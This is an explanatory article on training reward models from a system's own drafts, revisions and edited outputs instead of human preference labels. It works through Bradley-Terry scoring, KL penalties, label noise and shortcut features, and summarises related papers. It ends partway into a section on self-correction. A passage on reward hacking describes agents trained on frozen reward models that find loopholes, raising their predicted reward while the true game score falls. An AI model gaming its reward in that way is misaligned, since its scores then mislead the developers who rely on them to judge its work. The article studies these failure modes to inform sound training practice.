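# Training reward models on a system's own intermediate outputs instead of human labels

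## Reward models, preference labels and intermediate artifacts

A reward model is a model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers build one when they can recognise good work, such as a helpful answer or a well-argued report, but cannot write a formula for it. Usually, people read two outputs for the same request and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen output the higher score. The system that produced the outputs, called the policy, is then trained to earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) traces the present form of RLHF, with these three steps, to work on summarisation.

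Human labeling is slow and expensive, so some developers now compute preference labels from the system's own intermediate outputs. An AI system that works in stages produces drafts, notes, reasoning steps and abandoned attempts. A rule can turn these into comparisons without anyone reading them, for instance by labeling every second draft as better than the first. The labels are only as good as the rule, though, and second drafts are sometimes worse.

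### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a town council asks a report-writing agent whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The agent produces two reports, A and B. A council officer reads both and prefers A. The reports form a *preference pair*, which is two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label is a *human label* because a person compared the reports.

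To learn from the pair, the developers need a link between scores and choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, starts from the idea that each item has a hidden strength p and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. The probability that a reader prefers A is then p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

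P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model gives report A a score of 2.0 and report B a score of 1.0, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(1), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the officer chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. The correction is proportional to the probability the model had given to the choice she did not make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Labels to which the model gave low probability therefore change it most, even when they are wrong.

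The reward model is usually a language model with one part replaced. In the common design Lambert describes, a small linear layer takes the model's internal state at the last token of the output as input and returns a single number. Developers typically train for only one pass over the data, because further passes lead to overfitting.

Comparisons determine only the gap between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to the scores of both bus reports leaves the gap at 1 and the predicted preference at 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common zero. A bus report that scores 2.0 is not necessarily better than a report on school meals that scores 1.5, since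 no label compared the two. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that what a reward model learns depends on which comparisons it trains on.

### From a score to a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The agent writes sixteen reports, the reward model scores them, and the council receives the highest-scoring one.

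The other use is training. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable, but developers rarely let it chase the score alone. They add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The quantity to maximise is the average of

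r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The weight β sets how much a given departure costs. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it has seen, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model is equally likely to write report A and report B, the trained policy favours A by a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 1 that is 2.7 to 1, the same odds as the reader's. With β = 0.1 it is about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference or a mild labelling error into near certainty.

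Rafailov and colleagues solved the same formula for the reward, which gives r = β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one output's score is subtracted from another's, so the policy can train directly on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It still needs preference pairs, so a bad labelling rule also harms a policy trained with DPO.

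Maximising a reward model's score can be unsafe even when the labels are good. In *reward hacking*, a policy raises its reward score without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, training agents on nine video games with learned rewards. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents from scratch against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real game score fell. The problem arises when the policy reaches behaviour that no label has covered. It does not require careless labelling, since the labels in most of the experiments came from a program that read the true game score. When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues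 found no persistent reward hacking, because new labels could mark down each exploit once it became common.

### Why developers look for other labels

Continued labelling is expensive. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare pairs of research reports for more than 5,000 queries, a job much like the council officer's. At least three people read each pair, and the guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on it. At 10 minutes each, that comes to about 2,500 hours of expert reading, before counting the calibration round, audits and repeats. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that each person provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that producing outputs costs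 little compared with labelling them, so a developer usually has far more candidate pairs than labels.

Annotators also disagree. Lv and colleagues settled each pair by majority vote and discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth reader. How often annotators disagree and which biases they share both matter when comparing their labels with automatic ones.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of reward sources, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed set of preference pairs can give poor coverage as the policy changes. For example, labels on last year's clumsy bus reports may teach a reward model to spot missing sections and broken citations, but they help little once every report has all its sections and the remaining faults are in the cost model.

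The last reason is that some work is too long or too difficult for people to judge unaided. Yang and colleagues expect evaluators to need help from models in finding errors as tasks approach or exceed expert level. An automatic rule can label such work, but nobody can easily check whether the labels are right. Such rules are easier to justify when the problem is cost, because a developer can still afford to have people check a sample.

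### The trail a system leaves

An *intermediate artifact* is anything a system produces on the way to its final output, such as notes, drafts, reasoning steps, competing samples, states of a task, or outputs of earlier versions of the model. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, use the term only for work products that a system deliberately keeps, with a version, a status and a record of dependencies. They exclude the model's private chain of thought. The wider sense is more useful for labelling, because a rule can compare two reasoning steps as readily as two stored documents.

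The report-writing agent keeps four things when it answers the council: notes on its sources, draft 1, draft 2 and the final report. The last three are all attempts at the same task. If later counts as better, they give three preference pairs without a reader:

- draft 2 chosen over draft 1
- the final report chosen over draft 2
- the final report chosen over draft 1

The notes are left out of the preference data because they are not attempts at a report. A reward model trained to rank reports above notes would mostly learn what a report looks like.

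Each of these labels is an *artifact label*: a rule computed it from intermediate artifacts, and no person compared the two outputs. Real agents can supply many of them. The agent that Lv and colleagues trained maintains a memory, a plan and a report as stored state, updated at every turn, with a limit of ten turns. Ten successive versions of a report would make 45 pairs. (They did not use them this way, and took their preferences from the human readers.)

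Forty-five pairs from one run give a reward model much less information than 45 pairs from separate prompts. In the bus example, the third label follows from the first two, and if the agent spoiled the report in its last revision, that one revision makes two of the three labels wrong. Lambert reports a related problem with human rankings for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Its developers had people rank four to nine answers per prompt, and the reward model overfitted when they mixed the resulting pairs into the data as if they were independent. They then combined all the pairs from each prompt into a single update.

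A stored version history can also mislead about why one version replaced another. In Rosen and Rosen's main example, a system drafts a memo with a recommendation on telehealth, and then a new constraint requires the plan to be budget-neutral in its first year. The system revises its criteria and rebuilds the memo. The old memo is out of date, but it may have been the better answer to the original question.

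### Five labelling rules

Order in time is only one way to get a label out of such material. The main rules, each with the assumption it needs, are these:

- *Order in time* puts a later draft above an earlier one, or a later moment of a task above an earlier moment. It assumes that work improves, or comes closer to completion, as the system goes on.
- *Success of continuations* compares two intermediate steps by what follows from them. If six of eight attempts to continue from one outline end in an acceptable report, and only two of eight from another, the first outline is chosen. The assumption is that the difference in success comes from the step and not from luck or from the skill of whatever continues it.
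- *Agreement or confidence* prefers the answer that most samples share, or the one to which the model gives the highest certainty. Asked ten times for the price of a bus, the agent might give the same figure seven times, and that figure wins. This assumes that correct answers recur while errors scatter, or that certainty rises with correctness.
- *The system's own verdict* comes from asking the model that wrote the drafts which one is better. It assumes that the model's judgement of its own work tracks the judgement of the people it serves.
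- *Deliberate degradation* takes an output, damages it and puts the original above the copy. It assumes that the damage makes the output worse in a way that resembles the policy's real mistakes.

Li and colleagues rely on the last rule for a reward model that scores image captions. One of their edits turns "two brown horses beside a red fence" into the same caption with a blue fence. Changing one colour word keeps the caption's length and style constant. They don't have a model write a bad caption from scratch because it would differ from the original in length and style as well as in accuracy, and the reward model would learn all of these differences. Length and style would then be *shortcut features*, properties that predict the label without making an output better.

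*Label agreement* is the key figure for any of the five rules. It is the share of pairs on which the artifact label matches the preference of the people the system is meant to serve. A rule's agreement can be high on one kind of work and low on another. For instance, revision may reliably improve early drafts of a report but make polished ones worse.

### Labels from outside the system

Judgments from a stronger outside model are another substitute for human comparison, and they are easy to confuse with artifact labels. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), on story generation, describes preference data in which models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet voted on pairs of stories and only pairs with high agreement were kept. Such a judge can have information that the system under training lacks. Its mistakes come from the judge rather than from that system, and a developer can look for them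 by testing the judge.

The other substitute is a check against something fixed, such as a reference answer or a test suite that a program must pass. These checks and human judgements are both *external anchors*, which are sources of labels outside the system that can confirm or correct conclusions drawn from the artifacts. Yang and colleagues consider execution results stronger evidence than confidence or consensus because these results do not come from the policy's own distribution. They also warn that people may have written the tests badly or chosen the wrong outcome to observe.

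In practice the categories overlap. Yang and colleagues classify methods by the evidence used when scoring an output, and they still have boundary cases. Math-Shepherd, a method for labelling steps in mathematical solutions, scores a step by the share of sampled continuations that reach the reference answer. The continuations are intermediate artifacts, but the reference answer comes from outside the system. If the majority answer replaces it, the same procedure depends on the system alone.

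Agents that operate software are another mixed case. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains how to build preference pairs from a checker that passes or fails each step. For example, if two attempts reach the same page and one sets a priority field to High, as the task required, while the other sets it to Low, the first action is labeled as preferred. Pairing single steps from the same page, instead of whole attempts, isolates the action that was wrong. Whether the label counts as external depends on the checker. A script that compares the field with the task's stated goal gives an external label, whereas a second call to the same model gives the system's own judgment.

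Other pipelines apply a rule first and an outside judge afterwards. *FinTrace* (2026), which covers agents for financial tasks, ranks a reference sequence of actions above the model's own attempt, but adds the pair to the training data only if Claude Sonnet 4.6 also prefers the reference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and model labels, using labels verified by people to guide language models that label the rest of the data.

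Finally, a person may supply one item in a preference pair without making the comparison. Ibarz and colleagues generated extra labels by ranking clips of an expert's play above clips of the agent's early play, when it had only learned to imitate the expert. These labels helped in three games where exploration is difficult. They were harmful in Breakout, because they ranked the expert's clips first even though the expert had not used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall.

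A small human sample can catch a failure like that if it is large enough. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports about 100,000 automatically collected pairs of stories. One of the collection methods labels pairs on the hypothesis that a model writes better stories when guided by a human-written continuation, and the check on that hypothesis covered 20 pairs. Even if all 20 had come out as predicted, the evidence would be weak, because a rule that mislabels 14% of its pairs would still label all 20 correctly about 5% of the time.

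## What a reward model learns from labels set by the pipeline

A rule such as "later is better" sets every label before anyone has looked at the texts. The chosen texts all come from the later stage but may have nothing else in common, so a reward model trained on the pairs learns to recognise that stage. It learns to recognise good work only to the extent that quality is what distinguishes the later texts from the earlier ones.

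### Why the score measures typicality

Suppose the report-writing agent answers the council's question many times, and each run has an early and a later stage. Let p_early(y) be the probability that the early stage produces the text y, and p_late(y) the probability that the later stage does. The rule independently draws one text from each stage and labels the one from the later stage as chosen.

Any two texts a and b can end up in a pair in two ways. If a comes from the later stage and b from the early one, a is the chosen text, and this happens with probability p_late(a) · p_early(b). If they come the other way round, b is the chosen text, with probability p_late(b) · p_early(a). Among the pairs that contain both texts, a therefore wins a share of

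p_late(a) · p_early(b) / (p_late(a) · p_early(b) + p_late(b) · p_early(a)).

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability, σ(r(a) − r(b)), equals this share. Taking the log-odds of both gives

r(a) − r(b) = log(p_late(a) / p_early(a)) − log(p_late(b) / p_early(b)),

and one score achieves this for every pair at once:

r(y) = log(p_late(y) / p_early(y)) + a constant.

So the best score measures how typical a text is of the later stage compared with the early one, and quality is not part of the formula. A report that is three times as likely at the later stage scores 1.1 points (log 3) above a report that is equally likely at both, whether the later stage produces it more often because of its sounder cost model or because of its longer introduction. An outstanding report that both stages produce equally rarely gets no credit for its quality.

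Li and colleagues prove a general form of this result (their Proposition 1) that allows the rejected texts to come from any source. The best score is the log of the ratio between a text's probability among the chosen texts and its probability among the rejected ones, up to a scale factor and a constant. The proof needs three conditions, and real training rarely meets them all.

The reward model must be able to give any text any score. Real models can't, so they learn an approximation based on the features they can compute.

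Any text that one source can produce must also have some chance of coming from the other. If every later report carries the heading "Final report" and no early report does, the ideal score gap is infinite, and the reward model can push its loss towards zero by checking for the heading. Li and colleagues note that their data break this condition, because some rejected captions describe a different image and would never occur among the real captions for the given image.

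Finally, the chosen and rejected texts must be independent draws. Li and colleagues train on batches of eight pairs and compare each chosen caption with all eight rejected ones. The proposition covers the seven comparisons with captions from other pairs, but not the comparison with the caption's own edited copy. In a small example with two possible captions, they find that including that comparison lowers the ideal score gap from 2.8 to 2.4.

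Independence also fails when a later draft is a revision of the earlier one. Suppose the score depends only on whether a report is correct, and revision corrects 12% of all reports and makes another 2% wrong, raising the share of correct reports from 50% to 60%. The best-fitting score gap between a correct and a wrong report is then log(12/2), or 1.8. If the rule had paired unrelated drafts with the same overall shares, the gap would have been log(30/20), or 0.4. Both gaps favour correct reports because the direction depends only on whether the property became more common, so pairing each draft with its own revision changes only the size of the gap.

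### What a policy does with such a score

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). If the reference model is the early stage and r is the score just derived, the result is proportional to

p_early(y) · (p_late(y) / p_early(y))^(1/β).

At β = 1, the early probabilities cancel and the policy reproduces the later stage exactly. This can be useful because the agent now writes in one pass what used to take several. When β is above 1, the policy stops partway between the stages. When β is below 1, it goes past the later stage and exaggerates every difference between the two, including unwanted ones.

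We assume that three properties of a bus report are independent: whether its recommendation is correct, whether it is long, and whether it is faithful, meaning that its claims match its sources. The table shows the share of reports with each property and, in the last column, how much the property adds to the score.

| Property | Early stage | Later stage (same as β = 1) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | Effect on score |
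|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 60% | 69% | 84% | +0.41 |
| Long | 30% | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% | +2.23 |
| Faithful | 90% | 85% | 78% | 59% | −0.46 |

Faithful reports outnumber unfaithful ones by 9 to 1 at the early stage and by 5.67 to 1 at the later stage, so the odds are multiplied by 0.63 between the two. Training at β = 0.5 multiplies the early odds by 0.63 twice, which leaves odds of 3.57 to 1, or 78% faithful reports. Training at β = 0.25 multiplies them by 0.63 four times.

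Length affects the score most because it changed most. A long report with the wrong recommendation scores 1.8 points above a short report with the right one, so the reward model predicts that readers would prefer the long report 86% of the time. Among long reports, one that is wrong and unfaithful scores slightly above one that is correct and faithful, because the fall in faithfulness from 90% to 85% is a larger change in odds than the rise in correctness from 50% to 60%.

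A developer who inspected the later stage might well accept losing five points of faithfulness to gain ten points of correctness, but at β = 0.1 the trained policy's faithfulness would drop to 8%.

Selecting reports by score causes the same problem, even without training. If the agent writes sixteen early-stage reports and the council receives the highest-scoring one, that report has about a 61% chance of being faithful. Unfaithful reports are rare at the early stage, but sixteen attempts often include a long one, which gets the highest score.

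Training often stops well short of these limits. When Li and colleagues ran DPO at β = 0.1 on pairs of their policy's own outputs, the loss fell only from 0.69 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The formula gives the direction a longer run would take.

### Random errors and concentrated errors

Among pairs in which exactly one report is correct, the artifact label in the example favours the correct report only 60% of the time, but that is enough for the reward model to learn to prefer correct reports. Among pairs in which exactly one report is faithful, the label favours the unfaithful report 61% of the time, so the reward model learns to prefer unfaithful reports. Overall label agreement can't distinguish these situations because it doesn't show which kinds of pairs are mislabelled.

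Random label errors are relatively mild. If a random process reverses a share ε of labels, regardless of the texts, a text that would have won a comparison with probability p now wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With 20% of labels reversed, a score gap of 3 shrinks to 1.2 and a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57. As long as ε is below one half, the better text still wins more than half its comparisons, so the ranking doesn't change.

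Two successive gaps of 1 shrink to 0.57 each, but the gap of 2 between the outer texts shrinks to 0.99 instead of their sum, 1.14, so no single set of scores matches all three figures. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting score depends on which pairs the developers sampled.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses random reversals of this kind. Its noise model comes from earlier research on classification with noisy labels, including Natarajan et al. (2013). If ε is known, a modified loss removes the bias. It multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1 − ε, subtracts ε times the loss for the reversed label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the loss on clean labels.

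The correction requires more data. Under the paper's assumptions about the policy and the data, the error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. The developer therefore needs 1.6 times as many at 10% reversals and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues showed experimentally that heavy random label noise badly hurts a policy when data are limited. A small language model wrote endings for film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They reversed 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs. With a separately trained reward model, the policy's average reward fell from 0.99 to 0.78, and the correction brought it back to 0.94. With DPO it fell from 0.99 to 0.88, and the correction restored it fully. Because they reversed labels at random and at a known rate, the experiment met the method's main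 assumption by design. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where nobody knows the true error rate, they assumed a rate of 10% and found smaller gains over ordinary DPO.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also finds that DPO is resilient to noise in individual data points but weak against preference pairs with reversed labels. A smaller β increases that resilience. When the pipeline sets the labels, however, a smaller β also amplifies every systematic difference between the stages.

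Concentrated errors are worse because they reverse the learned ranking where they occur. Suppose revision improves 95% of rough reports but only 30% of polished ones, and that nine pairs in ten concern rough reports. Although the rule "later is better" then labels 88.5% of all pairs correctly, a reward model that can tell polished reports from rough ones learns to prefer the worse version of a polished report with 70% confidence. Adding more pairs makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

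The correction for random noise makes this error worse. With ε set to the average error rate of 11.5%, it treats some correct labels on polished reports as noise, which raises the reward model's confidence in the damaged version from 70% to 76%. A human check would help only if someone sorted the errors by kind. About ten of 100 random pairs would be on polished reports, and those ten would contain about seven of the eleven or twelve wrong labels.

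### Shortcut features in practice

Length was the shortcut feature in the bus example. In a real data set nobody knows the shortcuts in advance, and high accuracy on the training task does not reveal them.

Li and colleagues tested this with reward models for image captions. They usually kept a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, frozen and trained only a head, a linear scoring layer on its internal states, which has 2,048 adjustable numbers for the smallest model. The chosen text was a caption from the web. In one test they trained the whole small model, using a caption of a different image as the rejected text, and it chose the right caption 99% of the time. It scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, which compares reward models with human preferences, just below the 56.3% that the same model scored with no reward training.

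The density ratio explains why. If the rejected captions are captions of other images, the best score is the log of how much likelier a caption is for this image than for images in general. That score measures whether the topic fits. The horse caption with the red fence and its copy with the blue one both fit a picture of horses far better than a caption about a kitchen does, so the pairs do little to train the reward model to distinguish them. The training also made the model rely more on length and style. On the part of the benchmark most sensitive to length, the model chose correctly 22% of the time, compared with 45% after training on edited captions of the same image.

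A second test paired a human caption, as chosen, with the policy's own caption for the same image, as rejected, so the two differed in author but not in topic. The head trained on these pairs scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It had learned to separate human from machine writing, and the benchmark's answers all come from models. When Li and colleagues used this head to select the best of sixteen captions, the selected captions contained more invented objects than randomly chosen ones in all four settings.

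In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in safety training for text models. They built preference pairs for 10,000 prompts in several ways and trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO. When GPT-4o's answer was chosen and the model's own answer was rejected, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could easily tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Yet models trained on pairs like these, where a stronger model's answer was always chosen, were the most vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

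The safest models came from pairs in which both answers were the model's own and a reward model picked the better one. These pairs differed from the others in labelling method as well as in the source of the answers. But Wang and colleagues also had a reward model choose from pools of answers by several models, and the resulting models were still less safe than those trained on the model's own answers alone. Mixing sources therefore seems to reduce safety even when the labelling method stays the same.

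The problem was hard to see on ordinary benchmarks, where average scores on five general tests differed by at most two points between the methods for the three models in the paper's main table. Some individual scores differed more. One Mistral model scored 37% on a test of factual knowledge when trained on pairs of GPT-4o's answers and its own, compared with 47% when trained on the original data. Its score on a test of truthfulness was higher with the pairs, at 50% compared with 39%.

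### Always rejecting the system's own outputs

Some methods label answers solely by their source. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The chosen answer comes from a fixed data set and the rejected answer from the current policy. After each round of training, the new policy writes new rejected answers for the next round.

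Chen and colleagues prove that a round that reaches its optimum turns the policy p into one proportional to p · (p_data/p)^(1/λ), where p_data is the distribution of the fixed data. This is the formula from the bus example with λ in place of β. Once the policy matches the data, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so another round on the pairs leaves the policy unchanged.

Fresh rejected answers can correct an overshoot if λ is large enough. For a yes-or-no property, each round trained to its optimum multiplies the policy's distance from the data, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 0.5 that factor is −1, so a policy that starts at 90% faithful with a target of 85% would go to 78%, return to 90% in the next round, and keep alternating. The swings shrink if λ is above 0.5 and grow if it is below. Chen and colleagues advise a larger λ for stability as the policy approaches the data. In practice,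 a round lasts a couple of passes over the data and need not reach the optimum, so the swings may not appear.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and later rounds less and less, as expected with a fixed target. Chen and colleagues describe the target as human data and acknowledge that it limits how good the policy can become. But the data set they used, UltraChat, consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The gains therefore show that a model can learn by contrasting its own answers with those of other models, but they are weak evidence that its own outputs contain a signal of quality.

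*Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to images. Its reward model, GAN-RM, is a classifier that separates about 500 target images from the generator's ordinary output. The best such classifier also computes a log density ratio, here between target and generated images. The classifier then scores ten new images for each prompt, and DPO trains the generator to prefer the highest-scoring image to the lowest.

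Fourteen volunteers compared images for 50 prompts and preferred the trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original 74% of the time, which is direct evidence that the target images were better in ways people care about. Liu and colleagues also report lower distances to a reference collection, JourneyDB, but the target images came from the same collection, so this mostly confirms that the generator's images became more like them. On automatic measures of human preference for Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM scored higher than a method trained on a million human-labelled pairs, but it scored lower than that method for the newer SDXL.

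Such a score can leave out whether an image matches its prompt. In Liu and colleagues' safety experiment, training with safe images as the target reduced the rate of inappropriate images from 42% to 18%, but the measured match between image and prompt also fell, from 0.698 to 0.591. GAN-RM takes only the image as input, so it doesn't penalize a safe-looking image for ignoring the prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that the method depends on good target data. It also depends on the target differing from the generator's output in the right respects.

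### Changing one fact at a time

Deliberate degradation limits how the two sides can differ. In about two thirds of their pairs, Li and colleagues change only the words for colours, numbers, sizes and positions, as with the red and blue fence, so the length stays the same. In the rest, they attach the ending of another caption, shuffle and drop sentences, or use the caption of another image.

The rule works even if some of the original captions are wrong. In a simplified model, we assume that a share η of the originals is correct and that editing always makes a correct caption wrong and a wrong caption correct. The best score gap is then log(η/(1 − η)) in favour of the correct version, or 2.2 if 90% of the originals are correct. But this simplified model assumes the same error rate for every topic. If most web captions were wrong about one kind of detail, such as a dog's breed, η would be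 below one half for that detail and the reward model would learn to prefer the error.

Heads trained this way performed well on benchmarks of human preference. With the largest Qwen3-VL model, the head picked the preferred answer on 72.4% of VL-RewardBench, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o, and roughly matched GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. However, Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark to choose which internal layer to read, and that choice made a difference of 5.8 points in one test. On the one benchmark where they tried prompting the same Qwen3-VL model to judge directly, it scored 64.6%, against the head's 59.9%. The head needs less computation, because it does not have to write out a judgement.

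Holding a feature fixed within each pair also leaves its effect on the score undetermined. If both texts in a pair have the same length, the label contains no information about length, so any effect of length has to come from other comparisons, here those between unrelated captions in the same batch. In repeated runs with the same labelling rule, longer texts tended to score lower with the 2-billion-parameter model and higher with the 8-billion-parameter one. On the length-sensitive part of Multimodal RewardBench, the smaller model's head was right 99.8% of the time and the larger model's head 18.7%. To make the score independent of length, a developer needs pairs in which length varies independently of quality.

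The choice of edits also shapes the reward in ways that a benchmark can miss. Li and colleagues ranked their edited pairs by how much the edit lowered the score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the clearest drop and another on the quarter with the least. The two heads scored nearly the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. The first head was worse at judging hallucinations, meaning claims about things that are not in the image (72.0% against 78.4%), but better on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%). CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of all pairs the edit came later than that, so the two sets differ in where the edits occur as well as in how visible they are.

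Edited pairs also teach little about how serious an error is, or about errors not on the list of edits. In a further test, the heads ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but failed to pick better captions from sixteen that the policy had written. Real captions differ in many ways at once, and the score gap from one planted error was small to moderate compared with the ordinary spread of scores among them. Larger edits don't help either. Changing about fourteen words instead of one raised accuracy on the training task from 82% to 99.6%, but moved the overall benchmark scores by less than a point.

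### Drawing the pairs from the policy's own mistakes

It makes sense to train a reward model on good and bad examples of the policy outputs it will choose among. Li and colleagues collected 3,462 pairs of answers, each pair generated by the policy for the same prompt. An automatic check decided which answer was better. For questions, it compared the answer with a reference, and for captions, it looked for objects that are not in the image. These checks are external to the pipeline, so the labels do not depend on an assumption about it.

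When the retrained head picked the captions, the share that mentioned an absent object fell by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's default output (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1), and by 4.1 points on caption prompts left out of training. The same check supplied the labels and measured the improvement, so the result shows that the captions contain fewer invented objects, but they may not be more accurate or informative.

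Meanwhile, the head's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. According to the paper's abstract, scores fell on every reward benchmark, but its results show a slight rise on one reasoning test, from 53.3% to 53.9%. About 70% of the new pairs concerned questions with a right answer, while the benchmark contrasts errors made by other models, so the two tasks are less alike than their names suggest. A developer who chose between the heads by benchmark score would have kept the one that was worse at selecting captions.

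Training the policy gave a less clear result. Li and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of the policy's own captions and answers, labelled in three ways. The share of captions with an absent object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with labels from the automatic check, 39.0% with labels from a head trained on edits, and 41.2% with random labels. When labels are random, the chosen and rejected texts come from the same distribution, so their density ratio is 1 and the best policy is the starting one. The 3.4-point fall in that run therefore came from chance or a side effect of training, and the labels may not account for the whole improvement in the other two runs.

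## Treating later drafts and later model versions as better

Order in time is the easiest label to collect, because any system that revises its work can record which draft came first. The rule "later is better" assumes that, on a randomly chosen prompt, the people the system serves would prefer the revised output to the one it replaced more often than not. Training on such pairs relies on three claims, each of which can fail independently.

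The claim that revision helps on average is weak support for labeling later drafts as better, because a preference pair records which output is better but not by how much. If revision makes three drafts in ten much better and the other seven slightly worse, average quality may rise even though the label is wrong for 70% of the pairs.

Revision also has to improve the drafts in the pairs used for training. A developer may check the rule on one set of prompts and then apply it to easier ones, or keep using it after the policy has improved. Revision can help less in both cases, because better first drafts leave less to fix.

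Finally, revision has to improve every quality that matters, because the reward model learns to favour the changes that make a draft worse along with those that make it better.

### Repairs and damage

For correctness, three numbers determine how good the labels are. Let p be the share of first drafts that are correct. Let a be the repair rate, the chance that revision turns a wrong draft into a right one, and b the damage rate, the chance that it turns a right draft into a wrong one. Repairs then make up (1 − p)a of all pairs and damage makes up pb. The rule labels every repair correctly and every damaged draft wrongly, so among the pairs where correctness changes, the label is right in a share of

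(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pb).

The table uses a repair rate of 20% and a damage rate of 5%.

| First drafts correct | Repaired | Damaged | Correctness unchanged | Label right where correctness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 80% | 4% | 4% | 92% | 50% |
| 90% | 2% | 4.5% | 93.5% | 31% |

The agent is equally good at revising in all three rows. The labels get worse because a better system writes fewer wrong drafts that revision could repair and more correct ones that revision could damage. Above the break-even accuracy of a/(a + b), here 80%, more than half the labels are wrong and the reward model learns to prefer wrong reports. To keep 80% of the labels correct when the system's accuracy is 90%, the damage rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

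Repeated revision has the same limit. If the rates stay fixed, each round moves accuracy a quarter of the way towards 80%, whether it starts above or below. Suppose an agent starts at 50% and the later draft is always labelled better. Among pairs where correctness changed, the label is right 80% of the time for drafts 1 and 2, 75% for drafts 2 and 3, and 70% for drafts 3 and 4. Pairing draft 4 directly with draft 1 works better, because the label is still right in 80% of these pairs and correctness changes in 29% of all pairs, compared with 12.5% for drafts 1 and 2.

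In every row of the table, though, most pairs contain two correct reports or two incorrect ones, so their labels carry no information about correctness. Since the best score measures how typical a text is of the later stage, the reward model learns from these pairs whatever else revision tends to change, such as length, tone or headings. A developer could remove these pairs only by checking which reports are correct, and those checks would provide better labels.

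The share of right labels also equals 1/2 + Δ/(2c), where Δ is the change in accuracy from first draft to revision and c is the share of pairs whose correctness changed. The labels are therefore right more often than wrong exactly when accuracy rises. Readers can thus judge the rule from published accuracies before and after revision, even where nobody used the drafts for training.

### Does revision make answers more correct?

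Several early studies reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this without giving the models outside feedback. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. After two rounds, all four models were less accurate than at the start on every benchmark tested.

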